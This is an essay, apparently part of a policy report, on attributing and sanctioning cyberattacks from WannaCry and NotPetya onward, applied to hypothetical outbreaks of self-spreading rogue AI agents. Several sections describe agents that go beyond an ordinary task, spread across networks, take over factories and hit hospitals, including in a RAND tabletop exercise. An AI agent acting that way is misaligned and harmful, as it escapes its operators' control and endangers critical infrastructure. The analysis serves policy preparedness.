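A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks international law, so a government under attack has good reason to identify who is responsible before it responds. It must also decide whether to name them publicly. Governments faced both problems in 2017, when two malicious programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world less than seven weeks apart. They are probably the nearest precedents for public blame after an outbreak of AI agents, because both did serious damage in countries that the attackers had no obvious reason to target.

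### Finding a culprit and naming one

Technical attribution means working out which machines, software and people caused an incident. Investigators collect network logs and fragments of malware from victims' computers and compare them with those from earlier attacks. SWP's *Attribution* (2021), a study by a German foreign policy institute, explains that these comparisons reveal more about an attacker's methods than about who gave the orders. Hackers reuse each other's malware, and they can plant misleading clues, such as a computer's language settings. Secret information may fill the gaps, but publishing it could show the attacker how an intelligence agency got it.

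Public attribution is a government's decision to name the party it holds responsible. The Dutch government, quoted in EU Cyber Direct's *Charting of national attribution policies*, describes political attribution as a "policy consideration" that need not have legal consequences. Ministers who are sure of the culprit may still complain only in private, or stay silent to protect a source or avoid retaliation.

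When Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, it identified the attacker and assigned political responsibility in separate steps. Its National Cyber Security Centre had assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". According to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, ministers then used that assessment and "the broader context" to judge that the Kremlin was responsible. They could not have learned this from the malware, so they relied on what they knew about who commands the Russian military.

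Early attributions can be wrong. When hackers attacked the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015, Islamic State was the first suspect. According to SWP, investigators later concluded that Russian hackers had posed as the group.

### Two outbreaks in 2017

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017. It locked the files on a Windows computer, demanded a ransom and copied itself to other vulnerable machines without anyone clicking on anything. British hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 treatments. The victims also included Renault, PetroChina and Russia's interior ministry. SWP puts the ransom payments at only about $35,000. The attack ended soon after a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found and triggered a "kill switch" in the code, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea is blamed for global ransomware attack*.

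NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, one of only two tax programs approved for Ukrainian companies that worked with the government. The malware then stole login details from infected computers and moved through internal networks, including private connections to companies abroad (Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, 2023, *MACI NotPetya*). It shut down much of the Danish shipping company Maersk and reached Rosneft, Russia's biggest oil producer. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but no known key could have restored the files.

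CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)* estimates that about 80% of the systems affected by the NotPetya attack were in Ukraine. The attack also reached Pennsylvania, where the Heritage Valley health system lost access to its surgery, radiology and cardiology computers for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
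| Reach | 230,000 to 300,000 computers in about 150 countries | Tens of thousands of systems in more than 65 countries |
| Estimated damage | About $4 billion | More than $10 billion |
| State accused | North Korea | Russia |
| Time until the White House named it | 220 days | 233 days |
| Other governments that named it | Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand | Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Lithuania, New Zealand, Ukraine |
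| First American criminal charges made public | September 2018, against one programmer | October 2020, against six military intelligence officers |

The number of systems WannaCry affected is uncertain. The Washington Times (2017) reported testimony to Congress that it may have affected one to two million before Hutchins stopped it.

### What the investigators had

The first public evidence of who was behind WannaCry came from security companies. Within weeks, Symantec had found earlier versions of the program and tied them to tools used by the Lazarus Group, a hacking team that researchers link to North Korea. WannaCry also used the same file passwords as malware from the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and its command servers and encryption resembled those in other Lazarus operations. Rafael Amado and Pasquale Stirparo, two researchers cited by SWP, compared rival explanations in May 2017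 and did not favour the one that blamed North Korea. The attack was crude and earned very little, which made the motive unclear.

Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, presented the American case in December in the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017). He described links to known North Korean tools, working habits and infrastructure, and said he could not share some of the evidence. A reporter said that code alone would not show that the country's leaders had ordered the attack, and Bossert agreed. He blamed the leaders partly because, he argued, everything in North Korea happens at their direction. That is a reasonable view of a dictatorship, but it comes from knowledge of the country rather than from the code, much like Britain's inference about the Kremlin.

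Prosecutors later published much more detail when they charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who had worked for a North Korean front company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes how investigators used email and social media accounts, shared code and internet addresses to link WannaCry, the Sony attack and an $81 million theft from Bangladesh's central bank. Outsiders could check some of these links themselves.

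Security researchers quickly recognised methods in NotPetya from earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid and government. In 2020, prosecutors charged six officers from one unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and alleged that four of them had written parts of NotPetya. Neither Park nor any of the six has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence against them.

### The months before governments spoke

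American and British intelligence had linked WannaCry to North Korea with moderate confidence by June 2017, a month after the attack. The American government waited until December to say so publicly. Bossert denied that this was too slow, arguing that a mistaken accusation would have hurt the country's reputation and security more than a quick one would have helped them.

Ukraine blamed Russia for NotPetya within days, but its allies took much longer. In January 2018 The Washington Post obtained documents showing that the CIA had concluded with "high confidence" that the Russian military was responsible, SecurityWeek reported. Britain and the United States accused Russia on 15 February. They coordinated their announcements, according to a Reuters report cited in The Hill's *Trump admin blames Russia for massive global cyberattack*, so diplomacy rather than investigation probably caused part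 of the delay. British officials had blamed North Korea for WannaCry in October 2017, two months before the Americans did, The Hill noted.

Defenders responded to WannaCry, as they had to Conficker, without needing to know who had written the malware. Jeanette Manfra, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, said her staff first heard about it from partners in the Asia-Pacific region, and then from Europe as it moved west. She credited foreign partners with giving the United States time to prepare. By nine that evening, she had representatives of more than 30 companies on calls, and her department published a technical alert the same night.

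Governments could spend seven months investigating because the kill switch had stopped the spread within days. Self-copying agents might have no such switch. Officials would then have to investigate while hospitals were still losing their computers, and voters would want them to name a culprit when the evidence was weakest.

### Who joined and who stayed silent

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, blamed North Korea for WannaCry, as did Japan. Russia and China did not join them, although Bossert said both countries had suffered badly from the attack.

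More countries accused Russia over NotPetya. Norway, Sweden, Finland and Latvia issued statements of support, but Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp do not list them among the governments that blamed Russia directly. Japan, France and India are on neither list, even though NotPetya struck the French company Saint-Gobain and a port in Mumbai. The European Union condemned both attacks in April 2018 without naming a culprit. Its members make their own attributions and dislike sharing the intelligence behind them, because doing so reveals their spies' abilities to other members.

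A long list of signatories can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Bossert said that the five other governments had seen the American analysis of WannaCry, which is different from each doing its own investigation. On NotPetya, the Australian Government (2018) cited advice from its own intelligence agencies and consultation with Washington and London, but New Zealand appeared to rely on its partners' findings, according to SecurityWeek. Eight or nine governments may therefore have been endorsing the work of only a few.

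Both states denied the accusations. North Korea repeatedly denied responsibility for WannaCry and called hacking allegations a smear campaign (Fortune, *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’*, 2017). Russia called the NotPetya accusation part of a "Russophobic" campaign (Volz, *U.S. Says Russia to Blame for Last June’s NotPetya Cyber Attack*, 2018).

### What a joint statement can achieve

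The main argument for joint statements is that rules weaken if nobody objects when a state breaks them. Russia had agreed to the UN's voluntary norms in 2015, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. If the victims of NotPetya had said nothing, other governments could have concluded that the norm did not matter. An accusation by nine governments is also harder to dismiss as a private quarrel than one by Ukraine alone, and it gives a small country some protection against retaliation. Preparing a joint statement can also teach governments to share evidence, which they would need to do in the next emergency.

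Governments did not make full use of this opportunity in their statements on NotPetya. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp found that Estonia was the only national government to mention international law directly. The others condemned the attack as reckless or indiscriminate without saying which rule Russia had broken. ICDS's *Responding to “the Most Destructive and Costly Cyberattack in History”* (2018), an analysis from an Estonian defence think tank, called the political response minimal and argued that Russia had no reason to change its behaviour or its story as long as its accusers withheld the hard evidence.

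Later coalitions were larger but not always united. In July 2021 the EU, NATO, the Five Eyes and Japan issued statements about Chinese hacking on the same day. The Elcano Royal Institute (2021), a Spanish think tank, compared the statements and found them much less coherent in both form and substance than the publicity suggested.

### The agency that lost the exploit

Some critics also blamed the United States for WannaCry. The program spread using EternalBlue, an exploit that attacks a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, had kept the flaw secret for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the NSA's tools and published them on 14 April 2017, four weeks before WannaCry. NotPetya also used EternalBlue.

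Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to the American military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". He wanted governments to report software flaws to the companies responsible instead of stockpiling them. President Putin also criticised the NSA, and doing so served his interests. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp connect the leak to Russia's interest in portraying American hacking as a danger to everyone.

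At the December briefing, a reporter asked Bossert how much the NSA was to blame. "Not at all", he replied, although he conceded that the government needed to protect its tools better. He said the government reported almost 90% of the flaws it found and kept the rest for national security, and that North Korea had chosen to turn this one into a weapon. CyberScoop's *White House blames North Korea for WannaCry ransomware outbreak* pointed out that his newspaper article accusing North Korea had not mentioned EternalBlue.

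Bossert was right that losing a tool is different from attacking hospitals with it, but his answer left out that the loss had made the attack easier. Microsoft also contributed by writing the flawed software, and many victims contributed by not installing the patch it had released 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Smith later joined the White House in blaming North Korea, so the two accusations were compatible. No government is publicly known to have demanded compensation from the United States.

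### In what sense were these accusations political?

There is little public sign in either case that officials changed the evidence to suit their foreign policy, which would be the most serious charge against them. Private researchers had pointed to the same culprits months before officials did, and Kaspersky, a Russian company, was among those that noticed similarities between WannaCry and Lazarus malware. People who doubted the North Korean link early on were also writing before prosecutors had published their account. Still, Florian Egloff, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that public attributions often lack transparency and are hard to verify. Outsiders cannot check evidence that governments withhold, so they cannot rule out mistakes in it.

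The timing is easier to explain politically. The WannaCry accusation came during an American drive to put "maximum pressure" on North Korea (The Globe Post, 2017), and Bossert said there was little room left for other kinds of pressure. But investigators had also had six more months to work on the case, and the public record does not show whether politics or the extra time mattered more.

Governments also choose whom to accuse. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 109 attributions by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and six by Japan. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the right balance* observes that states typically name their adversaries. This is partly because adversaries carry out many of the attacks, but allies also spy on each other's networks and seldom announce it. A government's accusation is some evidence against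 the state it names, but its silence about an ally is poor evidence that the ally is innocent.

Politics affected when governments publicly assigned blame, who joined them and what their statements left out, such as the EternalBlue exploit. On the public evidence, it did not determine which country they blamed.

The words used to describe NotPetya also affected insurance claims. No government called it a use of force, but insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck and the food company Mondelēz on the grounds that Russia's attack was "warlike". A court ruled for Merck in 2021, and Mondelēz settled the following year. An official who blames a foreign military for an AI incident could likewise make it harder for hospitals and companies to recover their losses from insurers.

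### China accuses its accusers

The pattern was reversed with Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments linked to the Chinese state in May 2023. They said the group had broken into networks that run American infrastructure. In February 2024, American officials added that it was preparing to disrupt those networks in a future crisis or conflict.

China denied the accusation and turned it against the United States in three reports, which its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published between April and October 2024. The center argued that the traces fitted a criminal ransomware gang better than a Chinese agency, and that American spies and security companies had invented the threat to get money from Congress. In the last report, it alleged that American intelligence disguised its own attacks by inserting text in Chinese, Russian and other languages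 into its code.

A false flag is possible, as the TV5 Monde case shows. But sharing a few internet addresses with a criminal gang does not clear a government, because state hackers and criminals can use the same rented or hijacked machines. The existence of a tool that could fake Chinese traces also does not show that anyone used it in this case. China may also have taken a different position in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as an indirect admission.

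Here the accused state used the accusation to portray its accuser as the real attacker, whereas in the 2017 cases a coalition used an attack to isolate the state it accused. If Washington and Beijing issued reports blaming each other during an outbreak of AI agents, other governments might choose which to believe based on their alliances.

### RAND's exercise with rogue agents

The American research organisation RAND has tested how officials might react if they did not know whether a rival or a rogue agent was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, "Robot Insurgency", over two months from spring 2025. Players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

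At the start of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to recommend. A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading worldwide and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

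| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the spread. The players regarded these options as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly prepare to fight China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation.

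They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. They also wanted a way to tell quickly whether an attack by an AI agent was deliberate or accidental. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

These results are only suggestive. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and only the fourth run had no analysts. Nobody played the Chinese government, which might have refused to cooperate or suspected an American attack. The exercise also gave the players a definite answer after a week, whereas the real accusations over WannaCry and NotPetya took more than seven months. Even so, real governments would face the players' dilemma. A government that prepares for war with China because it suspects an attack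 may lose the Chinese cooperation it needs before it learns that nobody ordered the attack.

### Could anyone prove that no state was behind it?

A state may be responsible for a spreading cyberattack even if the attack damages its own country or has no clear motive. NotPetya, which several governments blamed on Russia, hit Russia's biggest oil company, and nobody has fully explained what North Korea wanted from WannaCry.

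Similar code was the best early clue in both cases, but it could be less useful with AI agents. An agent can write new tools or copy published ones, including tools that North Korean hackers have used before. If investigators recover the agent's model, they may be able to identify who trained it, but knowing who trained an open-weight model does little to identify who deployed it.

Evidence of how the agent began would be more persuasive, such as a log showing an ordinary task, the instructions a person gave and the steps by which the agent went beyond them. In 2026, OpenAI could identify its own agents because it had such records. Investigators could also check who paid for the first server and read any notes the agents had left for themselves. Intelligence agencies might overhear officials in the suspected country reacting with surprise, though the agencies would be reluctant to publish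 that.

The table shows how much each finding, taken alone, might change an investigator's estimate of the probability that a state sent the agents, starting from an even chance. The percentages in the middle columns are invented for illustration.

| Finding | Chance of it if no state was involved | Chance of it if a state sent the agents | Resulting probability that a state sent them |
|---|---|---|---|
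| No trace of state orders on seized servers | 95% | 60% | 39% |
| A full log of an ordinary task going wrong | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| The suspected state denies involvement | 99% | 99% | 50% |

The last column is the state's chance of producing the finding divided by the sum of the two chances. Finding no orders on the servers is only weak evidence, because competent spies would hide them. The log is much stronger evidence if it would be hard to forge, so investigators would want to compare it with records held by the hosting company and the victims. A skilled agency might still fake the log and all of those records.

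Blame is also hard to assign when a state loses control of its own AI spying agent. Evidence would correctly show that nobody ordered the later attacks, but the state would still have started the outbreak.

### Why a denial says so little

A wrongly accused government would truthfully blame a rogue agent. A guilty government would have nearly as much reason to blame one, since admitting involvement could bring sanctions and claims for compensation, while denying it carries little risk and may keep undecided countries out of a coalition. If both kinds of government always deny involvement, investigators learn nothing from the denial, as in the table's last row.

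A state that launches a cyberattack could blame it on a rogue AI agent. Guilty states have used similar excuses before. ICDS describes Russia's suggestion that patriotic individuals carried out any attacks on Ukraine from Russian territory. A rogue agent would be even more convenient to blame, because it has no associates, employer or bank account in its own name for investigators to trace. Publicity about real rogue agents would also make the excuse easier to believe.

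An accused government could make its denial more credible by doing something a guilty one would find risky, such as preserving the disks and letting foreign experts compare them with the victims' logs. Some innocent governments would refuse because they had other secrets to protect, but an offer would still be some evidence of innocence. In June 2017, researchers at the CCDCOE in Tallinn proposed that the countries hit by WannaCry and NotPetya set up a joint investigation. The accusations that followed relied instead on national agencies and secret evidence. If AI agents were involved, including experts from rival countries would also help because each government would be more likely to believe that nobody had sent the agents if its own experts had examined the disks.

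## What follows a public accusation?

A government that blames someone for a cyberattack may also want to punish them. It can expel diplomats, charge hackers it may never catch, or sanction people and organisations. Governments designed their cyber sanctions for deliberate attacks, so after an incident involving a rogue agent, they would have to decide whether to sanction anyone.

### What a listing does

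The Federal Register's *Executive Order 13694* (2015), the basis of American cyber sanctions, combines the three usual measures. An asset freeze stops listed people from using money or property they have in the United States, although they still own it. A ban on dealings forbids Americans to give them money, goods or services, or to accept any from them. A travel ban keeps them out of the country. The Treasury does not have to warn them first, because they could move their money in seconds.

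Ministers or officials can impose sanctions without an arrest or a trial. The US Treasury office that runs the American sanctions lists says the sanctions order is for attackers who may be "beyond the reach of other authorities" (OFAC, 2016). Foreign banks also often refuse to deal with people on the American lists because they fear losing access to dollars.

### Four sanctions regimes

| Regime | Who can be listed | Evidence required | Who decides | Number listed |
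|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | Foreign persons responsible for or supporting harmful cyber activity that threatens the country | None stated in the order; courts usually defer to the Treasury | Treasury, after consulting the Attorney General and Secretary of State | Hundreds, counting cyber-related listings under other programmes |
| European Union, 2019 | Those responsible for, supporting or facilitating an attack with a significant effect | Stated reasons that must stand up in EU courts | All member states, unanimously | 27 people and 11 organisations in July 2026 |
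| Britain, 2020 | Anyone involved in harmful cyber activity, including by supplying technology | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" | A Secretary of State | More than 118 entries since it began |
| Australia, 2021 | Those who caused, assisted or were complicit in a significant cyber incident | The minister must be satisfied | The foreign minister, with the Attorney-General's agreement | At least a dozen, the first in January 2024 |

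The United States had still not used its cyber sanctions order almost 15 months after President Obama signed it, Martin and Inserra (2016) complained in *Loading…. Obama’s Cyber Executive Order Remains Unused*. It made the first listings that December, over Russian interference in the American election. In June 2025 President Trump's *Executive Order 14306* (Federal Register, 2025) narrowed the order from "any person" to "any foreign person". He wanted to stop officials from using it against political rivals at home, according to Jackson (2025) in *Trump Guts Biden-Era Cyber Order, Ends Sanctions for Domestic Hackers*. The change also means that the order no longer covers American AI developers.

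Britain can act fastest because its ministers can copy a sanctions listing from the United States, the EU, Australia or Canada without first having their own grounds for it. The UK Government's *The Cyber (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020* (2020), as amended in 2025, allow this for 56 days, which a minister can extend once for another 56. As with joint accusations, several countries may therefore list the same person or group on the basis of one country's investigation.

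### The EU's first listings

The EU imposed its first sanctions over cyberattacks on 30 July 2020, more than three years after WannaCry and NotPetya. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records six people and three organisations. The organisations included Chosun Expo, the North Korean front company that had employed the programmer charged over WannaCry, and the Russian military intelligence unit behind NotPetya. The other sanctions were for a Chinese spying campaign and an attempt by Russian officers to hack the world's chemical weapons watchdog. The United States had sanctioned Russian military intelligence in March 2018, citing NotPetya, and Chosun Expo that September.

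The EU maintains that putting someone on its cyber sanctions list does not attribute an attack to a state. The EU's *Council Decision concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2019) leaves attribution to each member state as a "sovereign political decision". This lets governments that disagree about accusing Moscow agree to freeze a Russian military unit's assets, even though the unit's official acts count as Russia's own under the rules of state responsibility.

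When the EU does want to accuse a state, it makes a separate statement. On 13 July 2026 it publicly held a branch of Russia's FSB responsible for spying and sabotage, and sanctioned people and companies the same day. This was the first time the EU had adopted cyber sanctions in parallel with Britain, according to EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026). Reuters' *UK targets Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026) reports that Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations. TCI Financial Services Commission's *Financial Sanction Notice 52 of 2026* (2026) shows that only 14 of them went on the cyber sanctions list.

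In an outbreak of AI agents, the EU could use this separation to list a hosting company in Russia or China without accusing the government there, but that government might not see the difference.

### Do cyber sanctions work?

The aim of sanctions can be to change the target's behaviour, constrain its activities, or signal disapproval. Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho studied two decades of United Nations sanctions in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016). They found that the sanctions changed the target's behaviour about a tenth of the time, and succeeded in constraining or signalling in a little over a quarter of cases. Most of the targets were governments and armed groups, so these rates may not hold for hackers. Evidence on cyber sanctions consists mainly of individual cases.

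The cases give little reason to expect deterrence. The United States first sanctioned Iran's Mabna Institute, a hacking-for-hire group, in 2018. *US Sanctions Mabna Institute Hackers for Iranian Cyber-Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports another round of sanctions against people connected to it. The EU listed the Russian unit behind NotPetya in 2020. Six years later, the Council of the EU wrote in *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) that the unit "remains active" in attacking Europe. Nobody knows how many more attacks there would have been without sanctions, but they don't seem to have made either organisation stop.

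Sanctions disrupt criminals more than spies, because criminals need customers and payments. After the United States listed the Russian gang Evil Corp in December 2019, American victims could no longer legally pay it a ransom. The gang kept renaming its ransomware and later used LockBit, another group's ransomware, apparently to hide who would receive the money. The sanctions and criminal charges did not put the gang out of business, but Britain's National Crime Agency judged in 2024 that they had disrupted it considerably.

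This helps explain why governments sanction people they cannot arrest. Evgeniy Bogachev was already wanted over Gameover Zeus when the Treasury listed him in 2016 for developing Cryptolocker, ransomware that the Treasury said had infected more than 234,000 computers. He may have had no assets in America to freeze, but the listing warned banks and business partners everywhere and took the government little effort. It also let the government show voters and allies that it had acted, which is probably a large part of the appeal.

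### Sanctions on hosting companies

Governments have increasingly sanctioned companies that supply criminals. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the Russian hosting company Zservers in February 2025 and a second hosting company, Media Land, that November. The EU sanctioned Media Land in July 2026 because it hid its customers' identities and resisted police takedowns. The EU also sanctioned Media Land's sister company, ML.Cloud, which had an address inside the EU, in Riga.

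The same month, the US Treasury sanctioned First VPN Service, which had helped ransomware gangs hide where they were connecting from. It was the first provider of its kind on the US sanctions list, according to TechSpot's *US Treasury sanctions a VPN provider and its administrator* (2026).

A hosting company is a better target for sanctions than a lone hacker because it needs network connections, internet addresses and a way to take payments, often from foreign companies that obey sanctions. But it can try to evade them by changing its name or moving its operations to another company. After the United States sanctioned a third Russian host, Aeza, in July 2025, Aeza moved part of its network to a British firm called Hypercore. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore four months later.

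Sanctions seem most useful alongside police action, because police remove the servers and sanctions then make it harder for the owner to buy new ones. Dutch police took 127 Zservers machines offline within a day or so of the company being sanctioned. European police had dismantled First VPN's network two months before the Treasury imposed sanctions, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026).

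### Whom could governments list if nobody ordered the attack?

In the five-country example, an agent built on a South Korean model and deployed by a Polish marketing firm broke into a Canadian hospital from a server in Singapore. Suppose the hospital had been American, British or French, and the damage had been much worse.

The American sanctions order does not clearly require that a developer intended harm. Since January 2025 it has covered foreign persons responsible for activities that "have the purpose of or involve" listed harms such as disrupting computers (Federal Register, 2025). The literal wording could cover a careless South Korean developer. But OFAC's guidance, written for an earlier version of the order, refers to "deliberate activities" and states that the aim is not to interfere with legitimate business.

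The EU would find it harder to put the developer on its sanctions list. According to the preamble of its sanctions decision, sanctions should focus on attacks that are "wilfully carried out". The articles also cover anyone who facilitates an attack "by action or omission", so a company could be listed for carelessly helping a criminal. But if nobody attacked on purpose, the company would not have facilitated a wilful attack. Although a preamble only guides how courts read a law, the developer's lawyers would certainly cite it.

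Britain's rules are the broadest. They cover acts and omissions that undermine a country's security "or [are] intended to", and a person can be involved just by supplying technology that "could contribute". On a literal reading, a minister could list almost anyone who publishes a capable open-weight model that later causes serious harm. When Britain listed the Russian hacker Yuliya Pankratova in July 2026, it repeated the wording on both effect and intent without specifying which applied, according to the reasons reproduced by the Cayman Islands' financial regulator (CIMA, 2026).

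The nearest precedent for sanctioning a developer is the case of China's Integrity Technology Group. The EU sanctioned the company in March 2026 for supplying products that hackers allegedly used to compromise more than 65,000 devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted restrictive measures against entities* (2026). Those attacks were deliberate, and no government is publicly known to have put a company on a cyber sanctions list for an accident.

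After hearing its side, Polish courts and regulators could fine the Polish firm that deployed the agent. An EU asset freeze would be much harsher, because a small company would immediately be unable to pay its staff, whereas a Russian hacker with no money in Europe would barely notice. The EU could probably treat the incident as an external threat, even though the deployer is Polish, because the agent used a server outside the Union. But a freeze would be a poor use of a power meant for people whom other laws can't reach.

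If the Singaporean hosting company switches the server off when warned, its conduct is not comparable to Media Land's. If it ignores warnings for weeks because the agent pays its bills, the comparison is fair. The wording on omissions in the EU and British rules would then help governments, because they could fault the company for its own refusal to act without having to show that anyone intended the original break-in.

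Sanctions on a large cloud company would also cut off its innocent customers. A government would need to give those customers time to move to another provider and permission to keep paying the company until they do. If the agents run on hijacked household devices, there is no hosting company to sanction, and OFAC's guidance rules out targeting "the unwitting owners of compromised computers".

### Tornado Cash and software that nobody controls

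The United States has already tried to sanction software that nobody could switch off, called Tornado Cash. It mixes cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. Its programs are stored on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record kept on thousands of computers. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change or remove the main programs.

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixing service. It said that criminals had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers linked to WannaCry. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them. The court reasoned that the law lets the government block only property, and that a program cannot be owned if nobody can alter it or keep others from using it. It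 noted that the programs had remained available to anyone with an internet connection despite the sanctions. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

The listing did reduce use of the software while it lasted. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) reports an immediate and lingering fall in the volume of transactions and the variety of users. The software hadn't changed, but people were afraid to use it. The website GitHub also took down the project's code, and the Treasury later had to explain that Americans could still lawfully publish and discuss it. Researchers studying a rogue agent's code would want the same assurance in advance.

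The Tornado Cash sanctions worked to the extent that they frightened customers, and a rogue agent has none. The legal obstacle is also different. Each copy of an agent runs on a computer that somebody owns, and it may hold money in a cryptocurrency wallet. The Treasury could list the wallet's address, and exchanges would then refuse payments from it. But American law requires a foreign person or country to have an interest in blocked property, and it is unclear who that would be if the agent earned or stole the money for itself. Exchanges could still freeze stolen money under ordinary criminal law.

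Governments can instead pursue the people who wrote the software. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, but could not agree on a charge of conspiring to break sanctions. The programs would have kept running even if he had been convicted on every charge.

### Would the threat of sanctions discourage early warnings?

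A company that discovers its agent in a foreign hospital's computers has to decide whether to tell anyone. Suppose a government listing would cost it $10 billion in lost business, and the chance of being listed is 1% if it reports the accident. Reporting then has an expected cost of $100 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 30% chance that someone finds out, and then the same 1% chance of a listing, so silence has an expected cost of only $30 million. But if governments list one in ten companies that they catch hiding an accident, the expected cost of silence rises to $300 million, and reporting is cheaper. These figures are invented, but they show that the threat of a listing discourages reporting only if governments treat honest and secretive companies alike.

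Fear of sanctions probably does not explain why OpenAI waited 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, since no developer had ever been sanctioned over such an incident. Sanctioning one developer could give others a reason to delay, particularly if that developer had reported the accident itself. Governments could avoid this by promising not to sanction a developer over an accident it reports promptly and truthfully. In a partial precedent, the US Treasury told ransomware victims in 2021 that if they had paid a sanctioned gang, a prompt and full report of the attack would count heavily in their favour.

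Existing sanctions could also hinder a clean-up. The FSB, the Russian security service that arrested members of the REvil gang in 2022, has been under American sanctions since 2016. A licence lets American companies deal with it over import permits and some investigations, but according to OFAC's guidance, the licence does not generally allow them to send it software or technology. An American security firm that had written a tool for removing rogue agents would therefore need permission before giving it to the FSB. The Treasury could draft a licence for that purpose now, while it has time to work out the wording.

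## Would the country that released an open-weight model be blamed?

Sanctions require a target, and after an outbreak of rogue agents, the developer of the model they run on may be the easiest one to name. Companies usually publish open-weight models under their own names, while the people who ran the first copies of the agents may never come forward. In late 2026 that developer would probably be Chinese, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

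### The gap between open and closed models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the date a publicly available closed model first matched it. Two other sources compare only hacking ability: *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

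| Comparison | Open-weight model | Behind closed models by |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot | 93 days |
| Overall, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Ergo, from Amazon | 177 days |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese | 4 to 7 months |

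Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Its lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. These figures leave out unreleased models, so the real lag may be greater.

In a joint report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) reject the idea that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was available only to selected organisations five months earlier. Five months is close to Epoch AI's estimate. By either figure, hospitals and banks have less than a year to prepare before anyone can download abilities that a closed developer thought too dangerous to sell widely.

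Other developers also often build on Chinese models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Chinese weights will therefore turn up in many incidents that have no other connection to China. As a hypothetical example, suppose Chinese state hackers used a Chinese model 90% of the time and everybody else used one 70% of the time. An investigator who thought there was a 50% chance of Chinese state involvement would raise that estimate to only 56% after finding Chinese weights on a server. As more people use Chinese models, finding one becomes weaker evidence of Chinese state involvement.

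### Tracing an agent to its base model

In the five-country example, the model's developer was South Korean. If the developer had been Chinese, the agent would have entered the Canadian hospital the same way, but the headlines would probably have been about a Chinese AI attack.

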